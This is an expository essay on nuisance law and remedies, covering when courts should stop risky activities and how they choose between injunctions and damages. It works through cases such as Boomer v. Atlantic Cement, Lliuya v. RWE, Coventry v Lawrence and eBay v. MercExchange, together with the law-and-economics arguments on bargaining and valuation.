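Justice Ryan agreed with the result but, according to LexPlug's summary of *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, thought that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability a court should require. If a landfill had a 10 per cent chance of poisoning a village's water, the majority's wording would let it operate because the harm is not highly probable, while Ryan's approach could well stop it.

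An economist would put Ryan's idea into a formula, though Ryan did not. If *p* is the probability of harm, *H* its size and *B* the benefit of the activity, a judge should stop the activity when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, that is, when *p* is greater than *B*/*H*. For an activity worth $1 million, the probability would have to exceed 50 per cent if the harm would be $2 million, but only 1 per cent if it would be $100 million.

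The majority's standard still helps neighbours get a hearing. In 2017 an Illinois appeals court revived a claim by 13 owners and occupiers of farmland near a planned sand mine. The trial judge had dismissed the claim without hearing evidence. According to the Illinois State Bar Association, the appeals court found their allegations about round-the-clock mining and daytime blasting detailed enough for the case to proceed. It did not decide that the mine would be a nuisance.

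### Charging a power company for flood defences in Peru

A threatened owner may want protection more than an end to the activity. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE in Germany for part of the cost of flood defences, arguing that emissions from its power stations had helped to melt the glaciers and made a flood more likely. He claimed a share of the cost equal to RWE's share of world emissions, which he first put at 0.47 per cent and later at 0.38 per cent, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. SpaceDaily gives the sum as €17,000, which implies a total cost of about €3.6 million at the original share.

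Lliuya's claim against RWE rested mainly on section 1004 of the German Civil Code. It lets an owner demand that whoever is responsible for an interference with his property remove it, and seek an injunction if he has reason to fear further interference. Klein (2025), in *Saúl Luciano Lliuyas Klage gegen RWE*, lists three conditions: an interference with property, a defendant who is responsible for it, and no duty on the owner to tolerate it. The owner need not prove fault. According to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, the responsible party must bear the necessary costs of removal even if it was not at fault.

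The first court, in Essen, dismissed the case in 2016 because so many emitters had contributed that it could not hold RWE responsible for a danger in Peru. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed and decided to hear evidence. Its two experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that they expected at most 20 centimetres of water, which would not damage the structure. Lliuya's own expert put the chance at 10 or even 20 per cent, because thawing permafrost weakens the rock above the lake. The court preferred its own experts and dismissed the appeal in May 2025, because Lliuya had the burden of proof and had not shown an imminent interference with his property.

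He would probably have lost under Ryan's approach too, since the flood the experts described was unlikely and mild. But the court considered damage to only one house. A flood from the same lake killed well over a thousand people in Huaraz in 1941. A claim covering the whole city, such as a government might bring, could be much stronger even at the same 1 per cent probability.

The Hamm judges accepted the principle behind the claim. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the judgment as the first to set out in detail that major emitters can be liable for climate harm under German private law. A passage translated in Bird & Bird's *Germany* says that section 1004 does not require the two parties to be neighbours, so distance is no defence. Because Lliuya lost on the evidence, none of this reasoning was needed for the result, and other German courts can depart from it. This gives some support to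 the claim in RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) that the attempt to create a precedent failed.

There is also a general objection to making people pay for prevention. A contributor to the law-review site Jotwell points out that most threatened injuries may never happen, and that owners who can charge someone else for precautions may take too many. Lliuya's claim largely avoids this problem, because hardly anyone would build an unnecessary flood defence if a power company paid only 0.47 per cent of the cost.

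### When the operator could not pay for the harm

If a court refuses to stop a risky activity early, the victims have to rely on damages afterwards, which are worth little if the operator cannot pay. Suppose a company wants to open a chemical store that would earn it $6 million but has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $500 million disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, so the store should not open. A company rich enough to pay for the whole disaster would expect to pay $10 million in damages and would give up the plan.

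But a company with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from a 2 per cent risk is only $1 million. It opens the store and expects to come out $5 million ahead, while its neighbours face $9 million of expected harm that nobody will compensate. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. With these figures, any company with less than $300 million would go ahead. A richer company could do the same by putting the store into a subsidiary with few assets, since the law does not normally make shareholders pay a company's debts.

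The company will also take too little care. Suppose a containment wall costing $3 million would cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The wall would reduce the expected harm by $7.5 million but the company's expected liability by only $750,000, so the company won't build it. Yet with the wall, the store is worth opening, because its benefits exceed the cost of the wall and the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm by $500,000. The best order therefore forbids the store unless the company builds the wall. Either a judge or a regulator could issue that order.

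Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares controlling risky activities through the threat of damages with having a regulator set rules in advance. Liability works better when the operator knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it. It is also cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise every operator. Regulation works better when the operator could not pay for the harm, or might never face a suit because the harm appears decades later or nobody can trace its source. Shavell concludes that using both is often best.

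The last two reasons for regulation apply strongly to chemical landfills. Wilsonville also illustrates regulation's main weakness, because the agency knew only what the operator had told it about the ground at the site. Like regulation, an injunction acts before the harm occurs, but the people at risk can ask for it themselves and bring their own experts.

Compulsory insurance could help by making more money available for compensation, and insurers have a reason to insist on precautions. But the required cover can be far too small. US federal rules require a hazardous-waste landfill to have cover of at least $3 million per accident for gradual leaks, and that minimum would pay for less than 1% of the harm in a $500 million disaster.

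Adding liability to regulation can also deter too much. In *Litigating Catastrophe*, Leach suggests asking whether regulation already deals with the risk, and whether the defendant created the danger or was trying to reduce it. For example, heavy damages against a flood-control authority might lead it to do less to control floods.

### The case for waiting

In the example, the chemical store without a wall should open if the risk is 1 per cent and stay closed if it is 2 per cent. Experts can seldom estimate the risk of a rare disaster that precisely. In the Lliuya case, their estimates differed by a factor of ten or twenty. Suppose judges believed that a hundred such stores each carried a 2 per cent risk, when the true figure was 0.5 per cent. Closing them all would give up $600 million in benefits to avoid $250 million of expected harm. Ryan's approach seems right in principle, especially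 where the operator could not pay for the harm, but for very rare events the decision may depend on a probability that nobody knows.

Stopping an activity can also create risks. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) makes this argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms even when the evidence is uncertain. At Wilsonville, for example, somebody had to dig up the chemicals and move them elsewhere, which carried its own risks.

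A judge may do better to wait for information than to decide at once. Suppose the 2 per cent risk is an average. There is a one-in-ten chance that the ground under the store is unstable, in which case the risk is 20 per cent, and otherwise there is no risk. A $1 million survey would show whether the ground is stable. Opening immediately has an expected value of minus $4 million, and a permanent ban has an expected value of zero. Surveying first and opening only on stable ground has an expected value of $4.4 million, so the judge should forbid the store to open until the company has done the survey.

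Some facts about a risk can be learned only once the activity is under way. Letting the activity start is reasonable if the harm would build up slowly enough for someone to notice and stop it, as the judge expected with the paper maker's river. It is much less reasonable if the first sign of trouble would be an explosion.

People may also sue for reasons that have little to do with the danger. A company that already runs a landfill may gain more from delaying a competitor than the lawsuit costs, even if it expects to lose. Residents may dislike the people a project would bring. *Feed the Hungry, but Not on Our Block* describes an Arizona case in which neighbours sued over a centre that gave food to poor people. The centre was already open, so the neighbours had to prove what its patrons had done. If they had sued before it opened, the judge would have had to predict how poor people would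 behave, and prejudice could easily have influenced that prediction.

Opponents of a planned site can sometimes challenge its planning approval without having to predict what harm it would do. In August 2025 a Virginia trial judge cancelled the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a planned complex of data centres on about 2,100 acres, because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing. The residents who sued did not have to prove that the data centres would be a nuisance.

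A claimant who wants a temporary injunction before trial must usually promise, or provide security, to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. This partly deters suits brought to cause delay, because a competitor with a weak claim risks having to pay for the defendant's losses. It can also prevent a village with a good claim but no money from getting an injunction.

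## Deciding between an injunction and damages

Once a neighbour has proved that an existing activity is a nuisance, the judge must choose between stopping it and making the defendant pay damages. For much of the twentieth century, courts in England and New York normally stopped it. The best-known departure from that practice is the New York Court of Appeals' *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), which let a cement plant keep covering its neighbours' land with dust if it paid them. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* ranks it as perhaps the most important modern American nuisance case.

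### A $45 million plant and $185,000 of harm

Atlantic Cement began production near Albany in 1962, in an area of small houses and businesses. Oscar Boomer, who owned a car-repair shop and junkyard there, and other landowners sued over dirt, smoke and vibration. *The Story of Boomer* (2005), by the law professor Daniel Farber, describes a family who lived half a mile from the quarry. The blasting cracked their walls, and the father had to scrape cement dust off his windshield with a razor blade.

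The trial judge found a nuisance but refused an injunction. He awarded damages for the harm up to the trial, so the neighbours could sue again as more harm occurred. He also calculated permanent damages of $185,000 for all the plaintiffs together, in case the two sides wanted to settle. They did not settle, and an intermediate court upheld his decision.

Refusing the injunction went against New York law. In *Whalen v. Union Bag & Paper Co* (1913), a pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million polluted a stream beside a farm, costing the farmer about $100 a year. New York's highest court ordered the pollution to stop, holding that the mill's much greater expense was no reason to refuse an injunction. Any neighbour who proved substantial damage could therefore expect one.

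Applying *Whalen* to Atlantic Cement would have closed a plant that had cost over $45 million and employed more than 300 people. All five judges wanted to avoid closing it at once, and they considered two ways of doing so:

- The court could order the company to stop the nuisance, but delay the order for eighteen months so that the company could look for a technical solution.
- The court could grant an injunction and cancel it as soon as the company paid permanent damages.

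Judge Bergan, writing for the majority of four, chose damages. He thought the solution would have to come from research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not speed up. If nobody had found it after eighteen months, he expected the company to ask for more time and a judge to be reluctant to close this one plant. Meanwhile, the threat of closure would press the company to pay the neighbours to settle.

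The payment would also buy a servitude, a lasting burden on the neighbours' land, so neither they nor anyone who later bought from them could sue over the same nuisance. Although the order was formally an injunction, it gave the neighbours only the protection of rule two, because the company could end it without their consent.

*Boomer* was new for New York but less so for the rest of the country. Antolini and Rechtschaffen list earlier cases with similar results, including a 1904 Tennessee case in which the court made copper smelters pay damages for their smoke but declined to stop them. In 1954 Washington's highest court upheld damages for dust from another cement plant.

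### Jasen's objections

Judge Jasen, the only dissenter, would have delayed the injunction for eighteen months. He accepted that the plant already had the most modern dust controls available, but thought the company could develop better ones. When the company started production, it knew that people lived nearby and how the plant would probably affect them.

Jasen complained that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" for a fee. Bergan answered that the payment would make good the plaintiffs' whole economic loss, and that public agencies remained free to act against the plant. Jasen's description is accurate, and the seriousness of his objection depends on whether the fee covers the neighbours' actual losses. The trial judge had measured economic loss to property, a measure that leaves out any value a family places on its home above the market price.

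Jasen also stressed the harm to everyone else who breathed the dust. But his proposed order would not necessarily have protected them, because the company could have used the eighteen months to buy the plaintiffs' consent and then kept emitting dust. Bergan was right that an agency is the better claimant for harm to the general public.

Jasen also objected that a company that has paid for all future dust has no further reason to reduce it. Bergan replied that the risk of having to pay permanent damages would encourage cement companies to do research. This answer works for a company that has not yet built its plant, because it can save money by choosing a better site or cleaner equipment, but not for a company that has already paid.

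At 6 per cent interest, $185,000 equals about $11,000 a year. If the company had to pay that sum for each year of dust, it would install a $5,000-a-year filter that removed two-thirds of the dust, because the filter would save it over $7,000 a year in damages. After a single permanent payment, the filter would save it nothing. Jasen was therefore right that permanent damages removed an incentive to reduce the dust, but the incentive was small. No plausible research programme would have paid for itself by saving $11,000 a year, and only the threat of closure would have put strong pressure on the company.

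Jasen's last constitutional point was that New York allows private property to be taken only for public use, with compensation, and that a forced servitude for a private company's benefit had no public use. Bergan relied on cases in which the defendants were elevated railways and a gas company, which served the public, and he did not explain why a cement company should have the same privilege.

One possible reply is that the trial judge's order would also have let the dust continue without the neighbours' consent, with the company paying in instalments, and few people would call that a taking. The majority made the result look much more like a compulsory sale by calling it a servitude. The objection is probably weaker today under the federal constitution, because the US Supreme Court accepted economic development as a public use in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), and a plant with 300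 workers could qualify. But in *Kelo* a city had approved a development plan, whereas in *Boomer* only the judges had decided that the plant was worth the sacrifice.

More broadly, Bergan thought that courts are not equipped to make pollution policy. Douglas Kysar disagrees, arguing in a passage quoted in *Tort and environmental regulation* (2017) that regulation may have become sophisticated partly because of private lawsuits. That could justify hearing such cases even when judges cannot solve the wider problem, but it is not a reason to choose one remedy over another.

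### What the company paid

After the case went back to the trial court, all but one of the claims settled. In 1972, the judge awarded $175,000 for the remaining claim, which concerned the Kinley family's farm. That was almost as much as the first estimate for all the plaintiffs together. Farber puts the company's total payments at about $710,000, nearly four times that estimate.

So the majority had compared the plant with much too low an estimate of the harm. A correct figure might not have changed the result, because $710,000 is still less than 2 per cent of $45 million. But the error gives some support to Jasen's side, since a judge who can replace an injunction with a payment should be able to estimate that payment.

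The plant survived and, after several changes of ownership, became known as the Ravena plant. In 2010 Lafarge, which then owned it, agreed in a settlement with the US government to cut emissions at its American cement plants, and it later replaced Ravena's old kilns. Public regulation therefore brought about the kind of improvement that Bergan had left to it, but some forty years after the decision.

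### The English test, before and after 2014

An 1858 statute, usually called Lord Cairns' Act, gave English judges the power to award damages in place of an injunction. That power is now in section 50 of the Senior Courts Act 1981. Before the 1858 Act, as *Injunctions to Protect Property* explains, common-law damages covered only past wrongs.

The Court of Appeal restricted the power in *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Co* (1895), where an electricity company's engines shook a neighbouring pub. Lord Justice A. L. Smith offered what he called "a good working rule", which Solicitors Journal's *Permanent Trespass* quotes in part. A judge may award damages instead of an injunction if:

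1. the injury to the claimant's legal rights is small;
2. money can measure it;
3. a small payment would be adequate compensation; and
4. an injunction would be oppressive to the defendant.

The pub's tenant got his injunction. Under this rule, a defendant must meet all four conditions to pay damages instead, so a company that does serious harm cannot avoid an injunction by proving that closure would ruin it. The judges, like Jasen, did not want a rich wrongdoer to be able to buy the right to continue the harm.

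An injunction can limit an activity without ending it. In *Kennaway v Thompson* (1980), the Court of Appeal followed *Shelfer* and granted an injunction to a woman who lived beside a lake used for motorboat racing. The court allowed the club to continue racing but restricted the number of events and the noise of the boats.

In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), the UK Supreme Court made it easier for defendants to avoid an injunction. The occupants of a bungalow in Suffolk complained about noise from motor racing at a nearby stadium and track. The trial judge had limited the noise by injunction, and the Supreme Court restored his order, but allowed the operators to ask him to substitute damages. Lord Neuberger's approach, put as steps, is roughly as follows:

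1. The judge starts from the assumption that a claimant who has proved a nuisance should have an injunction.
2. The defendant has to show why damages would be better.
3. If all four *Shelfer* conditions hold, the judge should normally award damages.
4. If some of them fail, the judge may still award damages after considering all the circumstances, including the public interest.

The public interest can include the jobs that would disappear and the pleasure of people who attend the races. It can also include the interests of other neighbours who suffer from the noise but have not sued. Planning permission may support the defendant's case, because a public authority has already considered whether the activity is good for the area.

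The judges disagreed about how far to depart from *Shelfer*. Lord Sumption thought it out of date and saw much to be said for treating damages as the ordinary remedy in nuisance. Lord Mance gave more weight to people's wish to live undisturbed in their own homes, which he thought money often could not replace. The decision therefore left trial judges with wide discretion and little guidance on how to use it.

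In 2025, the High Court found that a completed office tower in London was a nuisance because it darkened two nearby flats. The court refused to order any demolition and instead awarded the flats' owners £850,000 in total. Sums of that size would be hard to describe as the small payment that *Shelfer*, read strictly, requires before a court can award damages instead of an injunction.

*Fearn*, the Tate Modern case, could have shown how the new approach works when no building has to be demolished. The choice between an injunction and damages went back to the High Court, but no reported decision seems to have followed. The flat owners had a strong case for an injunction because the intrusion was serious and closing only the side of the platform that faced the flats would have left visitors with most of the view.

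### The American four-factor test

The most influential modern US decision on injunctions came from a patent case. A jury found that the online marketplace eBay had infringed a patent owned by MercExchange. According to the Federalist Society's *The Misapplication of eBay v. MercExchange, L.L.C*, the trial judge seemed to think that MercExchange did not deserve an injunction because it licensed its patent instead of using it. The appeals court reversed his decision, applying a general rule that patent owners who win get an injunction unless the circumstances are exceptional.

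The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). It held, in a passage quoted in *Injunctive Relief*, that creating a right is distinct from providing remedies for its violation. The claimant must therefore prove, as Dinwoodie and Dreyfuss, in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Law under TRIPS*, set out, that:

1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. remedies such as damages are inadequate to compensate for it;
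3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction; and
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Justice Kennedy added that the threat of an injunction can give a patent owner undue leverage when the invention is only a small part of the defendant's product. Bergan was similarly concerned about the pressure a closure order would put on the cement company.

The Court presented the test as established, and *Is It Time to Rethink eBay?* agrees that it was the long-standing rule outside patent law. Many scholars dispute this. Golden, Gergen and Smith (2012), in *The Supreme Court's Accidental Revolution?*, trace the four factors to the law on preliminary injunctions, which keep things as they are until a trial.

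The origin matters because, before trial, irreparable injury clearly means harm that a final judgment could not put right. Boudreaux (2025) points out in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* that after trial, the traditional question was whether money would be adequate. If that is the question, the first factor repeats the second. Some judges have given the first factor a separate meaning by reading "irreparable" as "significant", and have refused injunctions for harm that money could not repair but that they considered too small.

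The *eBay* test also moved the burden of proof by requiring the claimant to prove each factor. According to *The Traditional Burdens for Final Injunctions in Patent Cases c.1789*, judges could traditionally presume that damages would be inadequate, and could presume from past infringement that more would follow.

IPWatchdog's *By Codifying the eBay Factors, RESTORE Does Not Solve the Problem* (2024) claims that the *eBay* decision made patent injunctions nearly impossible to get, whereas over 90 per cent of patent owners who won their cases had once received them. The article is advocacy and overstates the change. In *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016), Christopher Seaman found that trial judges still granted about 72 per cent of contested requests. Companies whose main business was enforcing patents succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for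 everyone else. These figures exclude owners who no longer ask for an injunction, so they probably understate the decision's full effect.

### From patents to land

Courts soon applied the four factors to copyright, and *Did eBay Irreparably Injure Trademark Law?* reports that three federal appeals courts had extended them to trademarks. Courts have also applied them to disputes over land. In *Davilla v. Enable Midstream Pipeline* (2019), a gas company had left its pipeline under Native American landowners' property in Oklahoma after its right to keep it there expired. The trial judge ordered the company to remove the pipeline. The federal appeals court agreed that the pipeline was a trespass but set the order aside because the judge had not weighed the hardships and the public interest.

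State courts decide most disputes between neighbours, and *eBay* does not bind them when they apply their own state's law, though some have adopted parts of its test. The test may make less difference for land. Snell & Wilmer's *Injunctive Relief for Building Encroachment. Do I Have to Move the House?* notes that virtually all courts treat each piece of land as unique. A landowner can therefore usually show that money is inadequate, and most of the argument is about hardship and the public interest. When a building crosses a boundary, many American courts balance the hardships under a separate doctrine, although in 2014 Rhode Island's highest court upheld an order to remove a $1.8 million house.

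Judges are less free to weigh the public interest when a legislature has already done so. Boudreaux's example is *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court stopped a dam to save a small fish, the snail darter. Chief Justice Burger held that Congress had given endangered species the highest priority, so judges could not weigh the fish against the dam. Boudreaux would like courts to presume that anyone who proves a continuing violation of an environmental statute should get an injunction.

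The newest general statement of American law is the remedies volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which the Institute's members approved in May 2026. The volume treats preliminary and final injunctions separately. Irreparable harm appears in the heading of a section on preliminary injunctions. The sections on final injunctions cover whether the claimant could replace what he lost, whether damages would be hard to measure, whether he would have to keep suing, and whether the defendant could pay. Other sections cover undue hardship, the claimant's misconduct and unreasonable delay, which are objections that defendants traditionally have to raise and prove.

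Douglas Laycock, one of the volume's two main drafters, had earlier surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that the irreparable injury rule almost never affected results. He found that judges who refused injunctions did so because of the defendant's interests or those of the legal system, whatever they wrote about the adequacy of damages. If he is right, the tests differ in practice mostly in how they treat hardship.

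### *Boomer* under each test

| Test | Who has to persuade the judge | Probable result for the cement plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Whalen* (1913) | Neighbours, that the harm is substantial | Immediate injunction |
| *Shelfer* (1895) | Company, on all four conditions | Injunction, perhaps delayed |
| *Coventry* (2014) | Company, that damages would be better | Damages, with some doubt |
| *eBay* (2006) | Neighbours, on all four factors | Damages |
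| American Law Institute (2026) | Neighbours on the inadequacy of damages, company on undue hardship | Damages, unless the company's own conduct counts against it |

The company would fail *Shelfer*'s first and third conditions, because neither the harm nor the payment was small. An English judge might well have delayed the injunction to give the company time, as Jasen proposed. Under *Coventry*, the company could rely on its 300 jobs, but the judge would also have to consider the neighbours' homes and the other residents who breathed the dust.

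The neighbours would find it hardest to get an injunction under *eBay*. They could probably show that money would not make up for the harm to their homes, though this would be harder to show for Boomer's junkyard. They would also have to prove that the balance of hardships favoured them and that closing a major local employer would not harm the public. Evidence about lung disease might help with the public interest, but Jasen cited it for air pollution in general, so the neighbours would need to connect it to this plant.

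The balance of hardships depends heavily on which figures the judge compares. The plant's $45 million cost was about 240 times the original $185,000 estimate of harm, and about 63 times the $710,000 the company eventually paid. But $45 million was what the plant cost to build, which is not the same as the cost of obeying an injunction. If gentler blasting and covered conveyors had cost $2 million and reduced the nuisance to a tolerable level, the judge should have compared $2 million with $710,000, and the case for refusing an injunction would have been far weaker.

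The company's knowledge could also matter. Courts are usually less sympathetic to hardship that a defendant brought on himself, and Atlantic Cement chose a site where people already lived nearby. But it had installed the best dust controls available, so it was hardly like someone who builds on a neighbour's land after being told to stop.

Both opinions focused on the dust, for which nobody had a technical solution, but the neighbours had also complained of excessive blasting. A judge could have limited the size and timing of the explosions by injunction and awarded damages for the dust. That would have prevented some of the damage to the neighbours' walls without closing the plant.

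## Checking the choice against bargaining costs and errors in valuation

A judge who applies *Shelfer*, *Coventry* or *eBay* mostly considers what the order itself will do. Economists also ask whether the two sides are likely to bargain afterwards. If they can easily make a deal, a judge who picks the wrong winner will have little effect on how the land is used. If they can't, the outcome depends heavily on whether the court can value the harm reasonably well.

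### Coase's claim about bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase started this line of thought in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples was *Sturges v Bridgman*, in which the doctor won an injunction against the confectioner's mortars. Suppose the mortars are worth £300 to the confectioner and quiet £200 to the doctor. If they can bargain, the pounding continues whoever wins the case and only the payments differ, as with the dust in the example of the four pollution rules. If the figures were reversed, the pounding would stop whoever won.

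This works only if bargaining is free. Calabresi and Melamed note that this assumption must include perfect knowledge and no obstacles to a deal. They call the result a tautology, because if people can make every worthwhile trade at no cost, none will be left to make. Coase did not think real bargaining was free. He wanted economists to study transaction costs, the costs of finding, informing, bargaining with and binding the other parties to a deal.

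Even when bargaining is free, the amount of noise can depend on who wins, because winning makes a person richer. The doctor might be able to spend only £200 on quiet but refuse to sell it for less than £400. The mortars would then stop if he had the right to quiet and continue if he didn't. Krier and Schwab (1995) point out in *Property Rules and Liability Rules* that in such a case a judge cannot give the right to whoever values it most, because who values it most depends on who already has it.

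Apart from that difficulty, they conclude that a judge who expects bargaining to be easy can ignore efficiency and give the right to whoever deserves it.

### Holdouts and free-riders

Calabresi and Melamed use a proposed park to show how bargaining can fail even when everyone would gain. A thousand people each own a plot on the site, and each values his plot at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would each pay $100 for a park there. The land is therefore worth $8 million to its owners and would be worth $10 million to the town as a park.

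Suppose 999 owners have agreed to sell for $8,000 each, for a total of $7,992,000. The last owner can demand up to $2,008,000 for his plot, because the town would rather pay that than lose the park. He is a holdout, a seller who refuses a price above his own valuation in the hope of getting a larger share of the buyer's gain. If two owners each demand this sum, the total comes to $12 million and the town won't build the park. Every owner has a reason to be the last to sell and to exaggerate how much he values his plot.

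The town can fail to raise the money even if the owners agree on $8 million. An equal share would be $80 per citizen, but a citizen who claims not to care about parks keeps his $80 and can still walk in the park if the others pay. Economists call him a free-rider. If more than 20,000 citizens give nothing, the rest cannot cover the price even by paying the full $100 each.

A liability rule can solve both problems. The town takes the plots at an official price and taxes the citizens to pay for them. Calabresi and Melamed add that this may be worth doing even when a voluntary sale would eventually succeed. In their example, keeping free-riders out of the park costs $1 million, and persuading the owners to reveal what their land is worth to them takes $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties. The park goes ahead, but if officials could have valued everything for less than $1.5 million, compulsory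 purchase would have cost the town less.

Pollution creates the same difficulties. If 10,000 neighbours can each enjoin a factory, it has to buy out all of them. If none can, they have to raise a fund to pay the factory to stop, and each will hope that the others contribute. Damages avoid both negotiations.

Sometimes bargaining is difficult in only one direction. Krier and Schwab take an example from the legal scholar Mark Kelman. The owner of a beach can sell access to the public by charging admission at a gate, but if every member of the public had a right to enter, he could hardly buy those rights back one by one. A judge who was unsure who valued the beach most could let the owner exclude people, because if that decision was wrong, the market could correct it much more easily than the opposite mistake.

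Calabresi and Melamed recommended damages with two qualifications. First, a judge who knows which side can avoid the harm more cheaply should give the other side the entitlement, which requires no official valuation. Second, official valuations are unreliable. If identical plots have sold for $10,000 and an owner asks for $12,000, nobody can tell whether he is holding out or is attached to the place. According to Krier and Schwab, later writers mostly dropped the qualifications and taught the simpler rule that courts should use injunctions when transaction costs are low and damages when they are high.

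### What damages are worth if nobody can bargain

A small model illustrates how much damages can achieve. A factory would gain between $0 and $100,000 from running, with every amount equally likely. Its neighbour would lose either $20,000 or $80,000, with equal chance. The two amounts are independent, and each party knows only its own. The judge knows that both average $50,000, but not what they are in this case. Nobody can bargain after the judgment.

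The last column shows the factory's gain minus the neighbour's loss, averaged over all the possibilities. Damages don't appear in it because one side receives what the other pays.

| Rule | Chance that the factory runs | Average gain if it runs | Average loss if it runs | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One: injunction | 0% | – | – | 0 |
| Three: no liability | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
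| Two: damages of 50 | 50% | 75 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Two: damages of 20 | 80% | 60 | 50 | 8 |
| Two: damages of 80 | 20% | 90 | 50 | 8 |

With damages of 50, for example, the factory runs only if it would gain more than 50. This happens half the time, and its gain then averages 75. The neighbour's loss still averages 50, because the factory decides without knowing it. The average net gain is therefore 25 when the factory runs, and 12.5 across all cases.

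A judge who knew both figures would do better. When the loss is 20, he would let the factory run whenever its gain was above 20. The gain is above 20 in 80 per cent of cases and averages 60 in those cases, so the expected value is 0.8 × (60 − 20), or 32. When the loss is 80, he would let the factory run in only 20 per cent of cases, with an average gain of 90, so the expected value is 0.2 × (90 − 80), or 2. The average of 32 and 2 is 17, the most that any rule could achieve.

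Damages of 50 therefore produce almost three-quarters of the possible benefit, although the judge knows no more than he would under the other rules. They work because they make the factory use what it knows about its own gain. An injunction or a finding of no liability wastes that information. (Rule four, which uses the neighbour's knowledge instead, would yield 15.)

Damages also work well in this model when the judge makes fairly large mistakes in setting them. If the judge sets damages at *d*, the factory runs with probability (100 − *d*)/100, and when it runs, its average gain exceeds the average loss by *d*/2. The expected value is therefore *d*(100 − *d*)/200, which is positive for any *d* between 0 and 100. A judge who always awarded 20 or always awarded 80 would misjudge the average harm by 30, but would still do better than one who always enjoined the factory or always let it off.

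Kaplow and Shavell (1996) conclude in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* that, for some important harmful side effects, damages or pollution taxes work better than property rules even when the court has only limited information about the harm. This was a stronger claim than Calabresi and Melamed's because it didn't require the court to value each victim's loss accurately, and an unbiased estimate of the average loss could be enough.

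### Bargaining after the judgment

The injunction scored zero only because nobody could buy it out. Suppose the factory can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer for the neighbour's consent. It will offer 20 if its gain is above that. It will never offer 80, because even with a gain of 100 it would make a profit of only 20, while offering 20 gives it an even chance of making 80. Half of neighbours would lose 20 and accept the offer, and the other half would lose 80 and refuse. Cases with the first group are worth 32 on average, so the injunction is now worth 16 overall, more than the 12.5 from damages.

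If the neighbour sets the price instead, his best price is 60 when his loss is 20 and 90 when it is 80. Four in ten factories pay 60, which produces an average value of 24, and one in ten pays 90, which produces 1.5. The injunction is then worth the average of the two, 12.75, which is only slightly more than damages.

So the ranking depends on whether bargaining starts and who has the stronger bargaining position. Where the factory makes the offer, an injunction does better than damages if the factory can make that offer in more than about 78 per cent of cases. That seems very unlikely with 10,000 neighbours but could easily be true with one.

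Even two people can bargain badly, because each can deal only with the other and has a reason to bluff. The neighbour in the example would accept 20 but asks for 60, and so misses a deal with any factory that would gain between 20 and 60. Some writers preferred damages because of such strategic bargaining. The economist Mitchell Polinsky disagreed in *Resolving Nuisance Disputes* (1980). According to Krier and Schwab, he pointed out that the parties can also bargain, and bluff, after a court awards damages, and that the judge may set the wrong amount.

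In their numerical example of Polinsky's point, a factory could stop polluting for $100,000, while the pollution costs its neighbour $120,000. The judge mistakenly sets damages at $90,000, so the factory pays and pollutes, although stopping would be cheaper for the two of them together. The neighbour could offer the factory, say, $15,000 to stop, on top of the damages the factory would save, but damages were supposed to make such negotiation unnecessary. Polinsky concluded that, on realistic assumptions, the argument "could easily go either way".

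Ian Ayres and Eric Talley (1995) argued that when each side hides its true valuation, a rule of fixed damages can make bargaining easier than an injunction would. Kaplow and Shavell disputed this. Their own case for damages does not depend on easier bargaining, since it holds when there is no bargaining at all.

Writers also object to injunctions because they let the neighbour "extort" money. If stopping would cost the factory $1 million and the dust does $100,000 of harm, the neighbour may demand nearly $1 million for his consent. Krier and Schwab reply that neither side has an obvious claim to the $900,000 difference, and that damages of $100,000 give all of it to the polluter. They are right that damages are an odd remedy for unfairness. But a demand for too large a share can also prevent the deal, which is a loss to both sides and a better reason to worry about such demands.

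### Courts may value harm as badly as people bargain

Krier and Schwab mainly object that the usual argument compares real bargaining with ideal courts. They ask the judge to compare the costs of reaching a valuation with the costs of getting it wrong. If bargaining costs are low, the parties can correct either remedy. If bargaining costs are high but the court can value the harm well, damages are better. If bargaining and valuation are both difficult, Krier and Schwab see no general reason to prefer either remedy.

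They also think bargaining and valuation will often be difficult in the same cases. When a factory's dust falls on a thousand houses, the factory would have to reach a thousand agreements, and a court would have to value a thousand losses. The two problems are not quite equal, because a single holdout can block the whole purchase, while a court that overvalues some losses and undervalues others may still get the total about right.

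Krier and Schwab's conclusion is too pessimistic if the court's errors are random. In the model, damages do better than an injunction even though nobody can bargain and the judge cannot tell a loss of 20 from a loss of 80. Krier and Schwab's best answer is to question how the judge would know the average loss. The draft they read of Kaplow and Shavell's article had an example with three equally likely levels of harm, $500, $1,000 and $1,500, which make the best estimate $1,000. Krier and Schwab asked how the judge would learn the levels, let alone the probabilities, and at what expense.

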